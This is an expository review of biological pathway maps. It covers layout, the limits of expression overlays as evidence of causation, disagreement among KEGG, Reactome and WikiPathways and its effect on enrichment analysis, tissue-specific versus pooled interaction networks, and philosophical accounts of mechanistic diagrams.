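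People tended to answer questions about one time point, or a comparison of two, more accurately when the display showed one time point at a time. With charts in the nodes, they tended to be faster and more accurate at finding a node that behaved differently from the rest over the whole period. A single view worked better than several linked ones for questions about the network's structure. Because the best design depends on the question, a program could reasonably offer both charts in the nodes and a display of one time point at a time.

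In *A taxonomy of visualization tasks for the analysis of biological pathway data*, Murray, McGee and Forbes (2017) interviewed seven biology experts, from a master's student to a distinguished professor, about what they need. The experts wanted to see complex experimental data while viewing a pathway, and one needed to compare treated and untreated groups over several time steps. Several also stressed the importance of uncertainty, but Murray and colleagues found that pathway drawings rarely show it. Escher, for instance, could not display statistical significance when it was released.

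Partl and colleagues interviewed their collaborators at a medical university and learned that they usually examine the data for one path at a time, using the rest of the map as context. enRoute therefore shows detailed data only for a selected path. The biologist who tried it in two case studies found it intuitive, but had also helped to develop it.

### Hand-drawn and automatic layouts

On a hand-drawn map, each node stays in the same place whatever the data, so a reader can compare the same spot on two copies placed side by side, one for healthy cells and one for cancer cells. Partl and colleagues suggest that about four to ten copies are practical, depending on the pathway. They also found that experts prefer manual layouts, or at least consistent ones, perhaps because experts can recognise a familiar pathway by its shape.

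A hand-drawn map cannot show measurements of molecules that are missing from it. The gene that changed most in an experiment could be absent from the map, and the overlay would not indicate this. Users of enRoute can add a missing link between two nodes, but only if both nodes are already on the map.

An automatic layout can include every molecule in the data that has an interaction in a database. But it may move the nodes when the set of molecules changes, for example when a program draws only the genes that responded to a particular drug. Readers then have to find each gene again to compare two drugs. The program can avoid this by calculating one layout for all the molecules and changing only the colours, though the combined network may be too dense to read easily.

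When a dataset is loaded, Escher suggests adding the connected reaction with the largest value, and a user can build a whole pathway by pressing Enter repeatedly. King and colleagues value this method because it isn't biased towards well-known pathways. But two datasets could produce two different maps, so the method is better suited to exploring one experiment than to comparing several.

Enjalbert and colleagues arranged their map of bacterial metabolism, with 774 components and 1,232 interactions, by hand because no automatic tool could follow the textbook conventions they wanted, with glycolysis running down the page to a circular citric acid cycle. Pathview offers both KEGG's original hand-arranged picture, which keeps details such as where in the cell a reaction occurs, and an automatic version that makes the connections easier to see.

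### Automatic layout for SBGN maps

A layout program for SBGN has to follow both the notation's own rules and general ones, and Schreiber and Czauderna list both for Process Description. Nodes must not overlap unless one contains the other, lines must not lie on top of each other, and the inputs and outputs of a process must attach to opposite sides of its square. The general aims include short lines, few crossings and few bends. These aims can conflict, since removing a crossing may spoil the symmetry of two parallel pathways.

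The diagram editor yEd has an algorithm designed for Process Description maps, which works in three main phases:

1. It looks for an arrangement with few crossings and temporarily replaces each remaining crossing with an extra node.
2. It turns every line into horizontal and vertical segments, with as few bends as it can.
3. It places the nodes and bends on a grid and tries to keep the drawing compact.

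The algorithm treats each complex as a single box during these phases and arranges the contents separately. It also moves side branches out of the middle of cycles, as a person would. Its developers consider the results close to manual drawings for pathways of up to about 20 nodes, based on example drawings rather than a test with readers. The algorithm did not yet attach inputs and outputs to opposite sides of a process. The cancer atlas has thousands of nodes, so the algorithm is still far from being able to replace the atlas's curators.

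Another option is to reuse a layout that a person has already drawn. SBGN-ED can convert a KEGG map to SBGN and keep roughly the same layout, so readers who know the original can navigate the new map. Experiments provide only slight evidence that keeping nodes in place helps readers in general, but it may help them trace long paths or find a node by name in a large network.

### A coloured node is not a demonstrated cause

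When MEK and ERK are both red on a map of RNA measurements, the cell has more RNA for these two proteins, but the pathway may not be active. RNA measurements can't detect the phosphate groups that activate ERK, so a cell could have plenty of MEK and ERK but hardly any active ERK. The drug U0126 can also stop MEK from working without changing the amount of its RNA, so both nodes could be white while the pathway is off.

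Even an inhibitor's colour can mislead. Strong ERK activity raises phosphatase expression through the pathway's slower feedback loop, so a phosphatase node coloured red for high expression might wrongly suggest that the cell is shutting ERK down.

RNA doesn't always predict the amount of protein either. In the data that Enjalbert and colleagues used, bacteria that grew faster had more RNA for most enzymes of the pentose phosphate pathway, a side route of sugar metabolism, but not more of the enzymes themselves. Across four growth rates, the correlation between RNA and protein was 0.04 for this pathway and 0.68 for glycolysis. Yet the share of carbon flowing through the pentose phosphate pathway increased, which an overlay of the proteins alone would not have shown. Enjalbert and colleagues suggest that either the data are inconsistent or an unknown mechanism controls protein production.

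Partl and colleagues give an example from ovarian cancer. Many of the cell lines had extra copies of the gene for TRAIL, a signalling protein that can make cells kill themselves, and expressed it highly. This is unexpected in tumour cells, which survive by resisting cell death. But the cells had often lost copies of the genes for TRAIL's receptors, which come later in the pathway, and Partl and colleagues conclude that this made them immune to the signal.

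That explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from coloured bars. Two of the four receptor genes encode decoys, which bind TRAIL without triggering cell death, so losing them could make a cell more sensitive. A researcher could test the explanation by adding TRAIL to the cells and counting how many die, then restoring the missing receptors and repeating the test.

Published descriptions of overlays often omit this distinction. Kondratova and colleagues used the average gene expression of two groups of ovarian cancer patients to colour a map of how cancer cells become invasive. They described the difference as a "major activation" of the process's regulators in the more invasive group. The overlay shows higher expression in that group, but not whether the regulators were active or whether they made the tumours invasive. Statistical tests for pathways with unusually many changed genes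 have the same limitation if they use only expression data.

Measurements closer to the mechanism are stronger evidence for it. A biologist can measure phosphorylated ERK directly and colour its node on a Process Description map. But to show that ERK causes a cell to divide, the biologist has to block MEK and see whether division stops.

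## Where a pathway ends: disagreement among KEGG, Reactome and WikiPathways

Overlays and statistical tests of pathways depend on which genes someone put in the pathway. In *Consistency, comprehensiveness, and compatibility of pathway databases*, Soh, Dong and colleagues (2010) found 269 genes in KEGG's pathway for MAP kinase signalling, which includes MEK and ERK. The WikiPathways version had 31, and only 23 genes were in both.

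### Why the network offers no place to cut

A curator who maps the ERK pathway has to stop somewhere, because ERK's many targets all have connections of their own. *ConsensusPathDB 2022* (Kamburov and Herwig, 2021) combined 31 databases into a network with 19,610 human proteins. At least half of the protein pairs in it are no more than three interactions apart, so a curator who kept following interactions would soon have most of the cell on the map.

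Databases also disagree about where metabolic pathways end. Glycolysis produces pyruvate, which the cell converts to acetyl-CoA, which then enters the citric acid cycle. Stobbe, Houten and colleagues (2011), in *Critical assessment of human metabolic pathway databases*, compared where five databases put the conversion of pyruvate to acetyl-CoA. KEGG includes it in the citric acid cycle, two others include it in glycolysis, and the remaining two give it a separate pathway. The chemistry is the same in each case and doesn't determine which pathway the reaction belongs to.

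### How curators choose the boundaries

KEGG's curators draw reference maps that combine reactions from many organisms, and the database then matches each organism's genes to them. One map covers the metabolism of two amino acids, cysteine and methionine, in all forms of life. Reactome's curators record individual reactions and assemble them into pathways, which can be part of larger pathways. On WikiPathways, contributors decide where a pathway ends. According to Soh and colleagues, many WikiPathways pathways began as copies from established databases such as KEGG.

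MetaCyc, a database of metabolic pathways from many organisms, has more explicit rules for pathway boundaries. Altman, Travers and colleagues (2013), in *A systematic comparison of the MetaCyc and KEGG pathway databases*, explain that its curators set boundaries based on what evolution has conserved, what the cell regulates together, how the literature divides metabolism, and where stable metabolites with many connections occur. The curators also record alternative routes as separate pathways. MetaCyc has eight pathways for making methionine and four for making cysteine, while KEGG has one map for both amino acids.

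Both databases offer a larger and a smaller unit, and Altman and colleagues counted the reactions in each:

| Unit | Average number of reactions |
|---|---|
| KEGG map | 28.84 |
| MetaCyc superpathway | 14.24 |
| KEGG module | 6.22 |
| MetaCyc base pathway | 4.37 |

About 17% of MetaCyc's base pathways consist of a single reaction. Yet KEGG and MetaCyc have nearly the same number of reactions in pathways overall, with 6,174 in KEGG and 6,348 in MetaCyc. The difference in pathway size therefore comes from how the curators divide metabolism, not from how much of it they cover.

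In *ComPath*, Domingo-Fernández, Hoyt and colleagues (2018) report that pathways average 90 genes in KEGG, 50 in Reactome and 42 in WikiPathways. They also looked by hand for pathways that describe the same process, and found only 21 with an equivalent in all three databases. Much more often, a pathway in one database was part of a larger pathway in another, with 1,408 such links across the three pairs of databases. About 70% of Reactome's pathways had no match of either kind, compared with 35% for WikiPathways and 26% for KEGG.

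### How the measure changes the verdict

Suppose one database lists 100 genes for a pathway, another lists 20, and 18 genes are on both lists. The overlap is 18/20, or 90%, of the smaller list. The two lists together contain 100 + 20 − 18 = 102 different genes, so the overlap is only about 18% of their union. Even if all 20 genes were on the longer list, the overlap would be only 20% of the union.

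Soh and colleagues calculated "gene agreement" by dividing the number of shared genes by the number in the shorter list. By this measure, the two versions of MAP kinase signalling agree by 74%, but the 23 shared genes are only 8% of the genes that appear in either list.

Their second measure, "gene-pair agreement", does the same for pairs of genes whose products interact directly. In a metabolic pathway, a pair is two enzymes that catalyse neighbouring steps. Across all the pathways they matched, gene agreement ranged from 0% to 88% and gene-pair agreement from 0% to 61%. Their manual comparison of apoptosis (cell death) included Ingenuity, a commercial database. The union figures in this table follow from their counts:

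| Databases | Shared genes | Gene agreement | Share of union | Gene-pair agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEGG and WikiPathways | 38 | 46% | 29% | 16% |
| KEGG and Ingenuity | 33 | 37% | 15% | 14% |
| Ingenuity and WikiPathways | 26 | 32% | 12% | 11% |

Gene pairs are a stricter test, because both lists must contain both genes and the link between them. Soh and colleagues also replaced each protein family with its individual genes, which magnifies some disagreements. A single arrow from MEK to ERK becomes four pairs, and a database without that arrow lacks all four. Ingenuity's apoptosis pathway had 3,374 pairs among 169 genes, compared with 151 pairs among 89 genes in KEGG.

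Kamburov and Herwig also compared apoptosis, using KEGG, Reactome and WikiPathways, and found that 13% of the genes were in all three and 74% were in only one. The 13% isn't directly comparable with the 46%, because they divided by the union and counted a gene as shared only if it was in three lists instead of two. The figures therefore don't show that the databases came to agree less after 2010.

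In *PathMe*, Domingo-Fernández, Mubeen and colleagues (2019) returned to the smaller list of 21 equivalent pathways and averaged each pathway's overlap across the three pairs of databases, including metabolites and other molecules as well as genes. The cell cycle scored 0.70, apoptosis 0.43, MAP kinase signalling 0.40 and DNA mismatch repair 0.08. Another form of DNA repair scored zero, but only because two of its three source files lacked information needed for the conversion.

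Wieder, Frainay and colleagues (2021), in *Pathway analysis in metabolomics*, prefer to calculate overlap by dividing by the smaller set because pathway sizes differ systematically between databases. For equivalent pathways in KEGG and Reactome, they found a median overlap of 0.64 for genes but only 0.33 for metabolites. Dividing by the smaller set makes sense for checking whether a small pathway lies inside a large one. Dividing by the union is more informative for deciding whether two databases are interchangeable, because the extra genes in the longer list can change the result of an analysis.

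### Five versions of the citric acid cycle

Stobbe and colleagues showed that databases of human metabolism disagree about more than pathway boundaries. They compared KEGG, Reactome, HumanCyc and two reconstructions of the whole metabolic network, BiGG and EHMN. Even when they ignored differences in water, protons and electrons, they found only 199 of the 6,968 different reactions (3%) in all five databases. Pairs of databases shared between 11% and 28% of their combined reactions. KEGG and EHMN overlapped most, and EHMN's developers had started from KEGG.

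The comparison behind the 3% figure pooled each database's reactions and ignored pathways, so disagreement about where pathways end did not affect it. Some databases cover areas that others omit, such as transport across membranes. Differences in names and identifiers cause further mismatches. For example, BiGG's reactions use "D-glucose" while Reactome's use the more specific "α-D-glucose", so a program can treat the same reaction as two.

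Boundaries do matter when the comparison is about one pathway. The citric acid cycle has been in textbooks for decades, and Stobbe and colleagues expected high agreement, but only 5 of its 30 reactions were in all five versions. They traced the other 25 to three main causes, which sometimes overlapped:

- **Boundaries** explained 14 mismatches, including the step from pyruvate to acetyl-CoA.
- **The number of steps** explained 14. For instance, two databases convert citrate to isocitrate in one step, two do it in two steps, and EHMN includes both versions.
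- **Alternative starting materials** explained six, because some curators list every molecule an enzyme can use and others list only one.

### Enrichment analysis

Biologists often have a list of genes whose activity changed in an experiment and want to know which pathways it points to. Enrichment analysis tests whether a pathway contains more of these genes than chance would explain. In the simplest version, over-representation analysis, N is the number of genes measured, n is the number that changed, M is the number of measured genes in the pathway, and k is the number of changed genes in the pathway. If the n changed genes were a random draw from the N, the probability of finding at least k of them in the pathway would be

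P = sum over i ≥ k of C(M, i) × C(N − M, n − i) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If P is below a threshold, often 0.05 after a correction for testing many pathways, the biologist calls the pathway significantly enriched.

The formula includes M, so P depends on where a database draws the pathway's boundary. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 measured genes changed. One database lists 20 genes in a pathway, of which 5 changed. Chance would predict 1, and P is about 0.002. Another database lists the same 20 genes plus 80 more, of which 4 changed, as chance would predict. That makes 9 changed genes out of 100, and P rises to 0.053. The experiment and the biology are the same, but P is below 0.05 only for the smaller version of the pathway, even before any correction.

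Karp, Midford and colleagues (2021), in *Pathway size matters*, observe that researchers take great care over statistical corrections but seem unaware of how sensitive their results are to pathway definitions. Most also use the same database, KEGG. Mubeen, Hoyt and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Pathway Database Choice on Statistical Enrichment Analysis*, found 27,713 papers that mention both KEGG and "pathway enrichment", compared with 3,765 for Reactome and 651 for WikiPathways.

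Mubeen and colleagues tested how the choice of database affects results, using data from breast, kidney, liver and prostate cancers. They took pathways that curators had judged equivalent in KEGG, Reactome and WikiPathways, and ran three kinds of enrichment analysis. In over-representation analysis of prostate cancer, the Notch signalling pathway was highly significant with Reactome's version but not with the other two. The same happened with the pathway for producing a thyroid hormone in liver cancer.

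The choice of database sometimes reversed the result. One of the methods uses a pathway's arrows as well as its gene list to estimate whether the pathway is more or less active than in healthy tissue. For liver and kidney cancer, the result was that TGF-beta signalling was activated with KEGG's version of the pathway and inhibited with the WikiPathways version. A researcher who used only one database would not have seen the conflict.

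### Merging the databases

Mubeen and colleagues then merged the equivalent pathways, keeping every gene and interaction that appeared in any version. Notch signalling in prostate cancer was significant in the merged database, as it was in Reactome. For DNA replication in liver cancer, the separate databases' results were not significant and differed in direction, but the merged pathway was significantly less active.

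They consider the merged results more consistent and biologically plausible, but two results from breast cancer are hard to reconcile with that view. The three databases' versions of Notch signalling all showed increased gene expression, though only the WikiPathways result was significant, while the merged version showed a significant decrease. Hedgehog signalling did the same.

Simple counting shows how a merger could reverse a result. If three versions of a pathway share five genes with increased expression, and each has three more of its own with decreased expression, then each version has more increases than decreases, but the merged one has five increases and nine decreases. The actual method weighs genes by rank instead of counting them, and Mubeen and colleagues do not say what caused the reversals. Telling which answer was right would require an independent measurement of Notch activity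 in the tumours.

They also used pathway scores to predict whether a sample was cancerous, its cancer subtype, and how long the patient would survive. The choice of database had no significant overall effect on any of these predictions. This is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because almost every model could recognise a cancerous sample, survival predictions were barely better than chance with any database, and only two datasets had subtypes.

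Another option is to keep the databases separate and look for results they share, as Wieder and colleagues recommend where possible. *Proteomic signatures of mitochondrial dysfunction associated with atrial fibrillation in goats* (2026) did this with KEGG, WikiPathways and the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary of gene functions and biological processes. Only one pathway, oxidative phosphorylation, was enriched in all three. The analysis matched pathways by name, so it could miss a process that the databases name differently. For example, KEGG's "Citrate cycle (TCA cycle)" is called "TCA Cycle" in WikiPathways.

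Matching by name was also a problem in *Simulated metabolic profiles reveal biases in pathway analysis methods* (2025), which could match only 41 of the 142 pathways in Human1, a model of human metabolism, to KEGG pathways. In *Comparative Analysis of Acquired Resistance to Bortezomib in Prostate Cancer Cells* (2025), the same set of proteins pointed mainly to metabolism in KEGG, but also strongly to protein production in Reactome. Keeping only the shared results would have excluded protein production, even though the study's Gene Ontology analysis supported it.

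Results can also change between releases of the same database. Wieder and colleagues found that Reactome gained more than 200 human pathways between June 2017 and December 2020, so researchers should report the release as well as the database.

### Arbitrary conventions or different purposes?

Pathway boundaries may be arbitrary conventions. The citric acid cycle is good evidence for this, because it is a closed loop with an agreed textbook form, yet curators still drew its boundaries differently. Some of their choices are hard to defend on any principle. The cycle takes place in the mitochondrion, but BiGG and EHMN include a reaction that they record as happening elsewhere in the cell.

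Pathways with different names can also contain many of the same genes. Chen, Tripathi and colleagues (2014), in *Integrated Pathway Clusters with Coherent Biological Themes for Target Prioritisation*, found 25 pairs of KEGG pathways in which the larger pathway contained more than 80% of the smaller one's genes. One pair was oxidative phosphorylation, which supplies cells with energy, and acid secretion in the kidney. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,748 pathways from three databases into 77 groups based on shared genes rather than the curators' boundaries.

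Different pathway boundaries also suit different purposes. Altman and colleagues, who work on MetaCyc, say that KEGG's large maps are better for seeing every reaction that could affect a metabolite across many organisms, while MetaCyc's smaller pathways are better for describing what one organism does. KEGG's methane map, for instance, shows 23 reactions as present in a common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which doesn't produce methane. Smaller pathways also make enrichment results easier to interpret. If KEGG's cysteine and methionine map is enriched, the biologist still doesn't know which of the two amino acids is involved.

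KEGG's curators added modules to provide tighter functional units but kept the large maps, which supports the view that no single set of boundaries is right for every use.

There is also some evidence that certain boundaries follow the biology. Green and Karp (2006), in *The Outcomes of Pathway Database Computations Depend on Pathway Ontology*, compared KEGG with BioCyc, a collection related to MetaCyc that defines a pathway as a conserved unit of one organism's metabolism. They used several methods that search genomes for signs that two genes work together, and by every method, two genes picked at random from a BioCyc pathway were more likely to be functionally related than two from a KEGG pathway. Karp leads the BioCyc project, and part of the difference may reflect size, since genes in a pathway of four reactions will tend to be more closely related than genes in a map of 29. A fairer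 test would compare BioCyc's pathways with pieces of the same size cut at random from KEGG's maps.

Different purposes explain the differences in size well, but not why 74% of apoptosis genes are in only one of three databases that all claim to cover human apoptosis. Soh and colleagues suggest more simply that each group of curators has missed many genes and interactions. Curators can exchange these in a shared format such as BioPAX, but they still have to decide which ones belong in the pathway.

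Mapmakers can at least state the rule they used to set a pathway's boundary. If the rule is "proteins that ERK phosphorylates directly", readers can see why a protein two steps away is missing, whereas the title "MAPK signalling pathway" could refer to a set of 31 genes or one of 269.

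## Networks for one cell type or condition versus networks pooled from many

A curator has to decide which cells a pathway map describes. Most large maps are aggregated networks, which pool interactions observed in many tissues, cell lines and experiments, and sometimes in several species, so they describe no particular cell. Laman Trip, van Oostrum and colleagues (2025), in *A tissue-specific atlas of protein–protein associations enables prioritization of candidate disease genes*, point out that protein interaction databases typically don't specify the context of an interaction, although fewer than half of human proteins are found in every tissue.

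The alternative is a context-specific network, which covers only one cell type, tissue, condition or input, much as an attribution graph covers one prompt.

### A path that occurs in no cell

Suppose that protein A acts on B only in the liver, and B acts on C only in the brain:

```
Liver     A → B     C
Brain     A     B → C
Pooled    A → B → C
```

Both arrows on the pooled map are correct. But a drug that blocks A does not affect C in either tissue, unless B travels from the liver to the brain in the blood, as a hormone might. A reader of the pooled map would conclude that the drug does affect C.

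Longer paths on a pooled map are more likely to have a gap in a given cell type. If each arrow had an even chance of being active in that cell type, independently of the others, only one in eight three-arrow paths would be complete. This fraction is illustrative. Real interactions aren't independent, because those within a stable complex tend to occur together.

Even the makeup of a protein complex can vary between cell types. *There is no human interactome* (Washburn, 2016) discusses an analysis in which the proportions of a complex's members differed, often because one protein had replaced a close relative. A pooled map would show both proteins as members.

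### The dispute over date and party hubs

Pooling also affects how hubs, the proteins with many partners, appear in a network. A hub with ten edges looks as if it interacts with ten proteins at once, but some of those proteins may never be in the cell at the same time.

In 2004, Han and colleagues analyzed a yeast network of about 2,500 reliable interactions among 1,379 proteins. For each hub, defined as a protein with at least five partners, they calculated the average correlation between its gene's expression and that of its partners. They concluded that there were two kinds of hub: 108 "party" hubs with high averages, which suggested that they interacted with their partners at the same time, and 91 "date" hubs with low averages, which suggested that they interacted with different partners at different times or places. Deleting the date hubs from the network broke it into pieces, while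 deleting the party hubs had much less effect, so the researchers proposed that date hubs connect the cell's modules.

Batada, Reguly and colleagues (2006), in *Stratus Not Altocumulus*, repeated the analysis with 9,258 interactions, each reported at least twice. In a version of this network built around Han's proteins, deleting either kind of hub did no more damage than deleting proteins at random. Bertin, Simonis and colleagues, including Han, responded in *Confirmation of Organized Modularity in the Yeast Interactome* (2007) that an updated dataset did support the distinction. Batada's team also analysed that dataset and reported no sign of two separate groups of hubs in *Still Stratus Not Altocumulus* (2007).

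Agarwal, Deane and colleagues found in *Revisiting Date and Party Hubs* (2010) that much of the original effect came from a single date hub, SPC24. The classification also depended on the data. Han's group had counted a protein as a party hub if it passed the threshold in any one of five expression datasets. When Agarwal's group combined the five, the number of party hubs fell from 108 to 59. The type of interaction experiment mattered even more. All 259 hubs were date hubs in a network from yeast two-hybrid tests, which check proteins for binding two at a time, compared with 56 of 186 in a network from pull-down assays.

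The evidence is therefore against two distinct classes of hub, but it doesn't show that a hub interacts with all its partners at once. *Simple Topological Features Reflect Dynamics and Modularity in Protein Interaction Networks* notes that biologists typically don't know whether a protein's interactions occur at the same time or under different conditions.

### Filtering a pooled network by expression

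The easiest way to make a context-specific network is to take a pooled one and delete the interactions whose proteins are missing from the tissue. *The TissueNet v.2 database* (Basha, Barshir and colleagues, 2016) describes a database that does this for more than 40 human tissues. It keeps an interaction if the tissue expresses both partners, and users set the expression threshold. *MIPPIE* describes a similar resource for mice that sets the threshold at one RNA transcript per million.

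This method assumes that two proteins that can interact will do so wherever both are present. If the liver and the brain both contain A, B and C, the filter keeps both arrows in both tissues, so the false path remains.

Filtering also can't add an interaction that nobody has recorded, as Ideker and Krogan (2012) point out in *Differential network biology*. If two proteins bind only in stressed cells and every experiment used unstressed cells, the pooled network has no edge between them.

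### Inferring a network from tissue data

A second approach looks for genes or proteins whose amounts rise and fall together across samples of one tissue, on the assumption that they probably work together. This requires many samples. In *Sharing and Specificity of Co-expression Networks across 35 Human Tissues* (2015), Pierson, Koller and colleagues had only a few for most tissues, so even their tissue-specific networks pooled some data from related tissues, which made the networks more accurate.

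Also in 2015, Greene and colleagues combined thousands of experiments into networks for 144 human tissues and cell types. Their method gives more weight to datasets informative about the tissue in question. The follow-up paper *GIANT 2.0* explains that they inferred the networks because measuring tissue-specific function directly is still infeasible in many human tissues. An edge in such a network means that two genes probably take part in the same process, not necessarily that their proteins touch or that one acts on the other.

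Laman Trip and colleagues used amounts of protein instead of RNA. Proteins in a complex occur in fixed proportions, and cells often destroy the surplus, so their amounts should be closely correlated. They compiled 7,811 samples from 50 cancer studies, 5,726 from tumours and 2,085 from healthy tissue nearby. For each study, they calculated the correlation between each pair of proteins and used known complexes to convert it to a probability that the two are associated. They then averaged the studies of each tissue to produce an atlas of 11 tissues and 116 million protein pairs.

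Two proteins known to belong to the same complex scored higher than a randomly chosen other pair about 80% of the time with protein amounts and 70% with RNA.

The atlas also gives an estimate of how many associations are tissue-specific, though noise makes this hard to measure. Of the associations that scored above 0.5 in one set of samples, only 46.3% did so in a second set from the same tissue. The figure was 32.9% between different tissues. Laman Trip and colleagues therefore counted only the gap between the two comparisons, which was typically 18.8 to 34.0 percentage points, depending on the threshold. They added 7 points to the 18.8 for pairs that were undetectable in the other tissue because of gene expression, and concluded that over 25.8% of associations are tissue-specific. The true share could be lower, because 7 points was the most that expression could explain.

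If the estimate is roughly right, filtering by expression would identify little more than a quarter of the tissue-specific associations. It would also miss many that databases don't contain. The researchers drew a network of 66 brain interactions involving proteins related to schizophrenia, each supported by both the atlas and pull-down experiments on human brain tissue or neurons. The major databases listed only four of these interactions with high confidence.

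### Measuring two cell lines directly

The most direct method is to run the same experiment in more than one kind of cell. Huttlin, Bruckner and colleagues did this for the BioPlex project in *Dual Proteome-scale Networks Reveal Cell-specific Remodeling of the Human Interactome* (2021). They used 10,128 human proteins as baits in 293T cells, from an embryonic kidney, and 5,522 in HCT116 cells, from a colorectal cancer. The 293T network has 118,162 interactions. The HCT116 network has about 70,000, according to *BioPlexR and BioPlexPy* (Geistlinger, Vargas and colleagues, 2023).

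The two networks share 35,704 interactions, an overlap of about 50% when baits tested only in 293T cells are excluded. The overlap is much higher inside well-known complexes, with a median of 100% across 912 of them. Interactions found in only one cell line tend to link one complex to another. This is a problem for tracing a signal across a pooled map, because a long path is likely to use those links.

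More than half of the proteins differed in amount between the two cell lines, but this did not explain most of the differences in their interactions. For example, both lines had similar amounts of SMAD2, SMAD3 and SMAD4, which carry a signal from the cell's surface to its genes, yet some interactions among these three proteins appeared in only one line. Filtering a network by expression would have given both lines the same edges among them.

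Direct measurement also requires an assumption, that an interaction the experiment didn't detect is absent. When Huttlin and colleagues repeated 999 baits in 293T cells, the median bait recovered only 60% of its interactions. They attribute much of the difference between the networks to cell type, but 60% within one line is not far above 50% between two. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is a median across baits and the second covers all interactions. Still, many of the apparent differences may be missed detections. To reduce this problem, they accepted weaker evidence in the second line for an interaction already found in the first, and focused on groups of proteins instead of single edges.

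A cell line may also represent a tissue poorly. The 293T cells contain a viral protein that binds to and disables TP53, a protein that controls cell division, so some of their interactions are due to the virus rather than the kidney. *An atlas of protein-protein interactions across mouse tissues* avoids this problem by measuring interactions in seven mouse tissues, and reports more than 125,000 of them.

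### Drawing only what changes

Ideker and Krogan argue for drawing the difference between the networks for two conditions instead of either network alone. In a differential network, an edge means that an interaction has become stronger or weaker, and interactions that stay the same are left out. Ideker and Krogan call many of these constant interactions "housekeeping" interactions because they support basic functions such as making proteins.

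One example is Grb2, the helper protein from the EGFR pathway. Researchers measured which proteins were attached to it at six time points after adding the signalling molecule EGF, and repeated the experiment with five other growth factors. The set of partners depended strongly on the growth factor. A pooled map would show all of these partners around Grb2 at once.

Another example concerns genetic interactions, in which the effect of disabling one gene depends on whether another is also disabled. Krogan, Ideker and others made about 80,000 yeast strains, each with two of 418 genes disabled or weakened, and grew them with and without a chemical that damages DNA. A strain that grew better than expected got a positive score, and one that grew worse got a negative score. The differential score is

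D = score with the chemical − score without it

Of the interactions they detected with the chemical, 53% were not detectable without it. To separate real changes from noise, they compared each D with the differences between repeat experiments under the same condition. The subtraction showed that the gene *CBF1* has a role in the response to DNA damage, which was not apparent from either network alone.

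Subtracting one condition's score from the other's cancels errors that affect both equally, but it increases independent errors. If each score's independent error has a variance of σ², the difference has an error variance of 2σ², so the typical error is about 1.4 times as large. One way around this is to look for groups of proteins instead of single edges. *Contrast subgraphs allow comparing homogeneous and heterogeneous networks derived from omics data* compares three human cell lines in pairs and finds sets of 143 to 204 proteins that are more densely connected in one line than in another.

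A differential drawing also leaves out the original scores. A change from +3 to 0 and a change from 0 to −3 both give D = −3, although the first means an interaction was lost and the second means one appeared. If MEK activates ERK equally in both conditions, the drawing has no arrow between them, even when a reader needs that arrow to see how a change in Raf reaches the nucleus. A differential network is therefore easiest to understand next to at least one of the networks it came from.

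### What pooling is good for

Zhang (2025) notes in *Predicting protein-protein interactions in the human proteome* that large interaction experiments miss many real interactions, report some false ones, and often test proteins under unnatural conditions. Pooling experiments helps reduce both the missed interactions and the false ones. For example, if five independent experiments each detect 60% of real interactions and wrongly report 1% of non-interacting pairs, a database that accepts any pair reported by at least two of them will include 91% of the real interactions and about 0.1% of the non-interacting pairs.

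*Network propagation for GWAS analysis*, a guide to finding disease genes, describes a composite network called PCNet that keeps an interaction only if at least two of its source networks support it. Pooling can also improve a network for a single tissue. In the 2025 atlas, the combined scores for a tissue recovered known interactions better than all but one of the individual studies.

But the calculation assumes that a real interaction occurs in the cells used in all five experiments. If it occurs only in the brain, and only one experiment used brain cells, the two-report rule will almost always discard it. The rule is meant to remove noise, but it therefore also favours interactions common to all cells.

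Pooling networks from many tissues can hide why a disease harms some tissues and not others. Many genes behind hereditary diseases are active throughout the body but cause harm in only a few tissues. In *Interactome Analysis*, a news report on a study of such genes, Madhusoodanan writes that their proteins are significantly more likely than others to have tissue-specific interactions. A pooled map shows these proteins and their partners but not which organ the disease will affect.

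Pooled maps also serve as a common reference, so researchers studying different tissues can find ERK in the same place and compare what surrounds it.

### Marking contexts on a pooled map

Mapmakers can keep this advantage by drawing the pooled map once and recording where each interaction occurs. For the liver and brain example, with a third tissue added, the stored model could contain:

| Interaction | Liver | Brain | Kidney |
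|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Found | Not found | Not tested |
| B → C | Not found | Found | Not tested |

A reader who selects the liver would see A → B in full colour and B → C in grey. Colouring the nodes by expression could not show this difference between the arrows. An interaction untested in the kidney needs a third style, such as a dashed line, because it may well occur there. The rxncon format similarly distinguishes "no effect" from "not known".

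Laman Trip and colleagues use a version of this design in some of their figures. Thin grey lines show associations likely in every tissue, and thick coloured lines show those likely in only one. In one figure, the links between haemoglobin and several proteins related to anaemia are drawn in the colour for blood. *Diffany* (Van Landeghem, Van Parys and colleagues, 2016) combines a pooled map with differential networks. The program compares any number of conditions with a single reference network and can draw the changes in each.

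Software can also use the records to check a path before showing it, by looking for a tissue in which every arrow occurs. If A → B is recorded only in the liver and B → C only in the brain, the software can reject A → B → C. A path that passes this test could still be false, because two interactions in the same tissue may occur in different cells or at different times.

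## Philosophers on diagrams and mechanistic explanation

Biologists decide what to put on a map based on what they need it for. Philosophers of science have asked the related question of what a description of MEK, ERK and neighbouring molecules must include to explain anything. Since 2000, their answers have given diagrams an unusually large role.

### Parts, activities and organisation

For much of the twentieth century, the standard view in philosophy was that explaining an event means deriving it from a law of nature. Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue in *Explanation* (2005) that this view fits biology badly. For example, there is a fixed ratio between the oxygen a cell uses and the ATP it makes. Even if someone called this ratio a law, biologists would still want to know why it holds. The ratio is fixed because the step that makes ATP occurs three times in a sequence of reactions that ends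 with the formation of water.

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) proposed that explanations in molecular biology describe mechanisms, which they define as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. MEK and ERK are entities, and binding and phosphorylating are activities. Organisation covers the location of the entities and the order, rate and duration of their activities. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition is similar, but they worry that talk of starting and finishing makes people think of mechanisms as linear. The loop in which ERK inhibits Raf, for instance, has no natural finishing point.

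If explaining means deriving something from a law, the explanation consists of sentences and a picture only helps people follow them, but a diagram can present the explanation itself if explaining means showing how parts act on one another. Machamer and colleagues treat each arrow in A → B → C as an activity. Someone who can't say what activity an arrow stands for has a gap in their explanation.

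They call a description with such gaps a sketch. A schema also leaves out detail, but biologists know how to fill it in. MEK → ERK is a schema for a biologist who can replace the arrow with phosphorylation and a sketch for one who knows only that MEK affects ERK.

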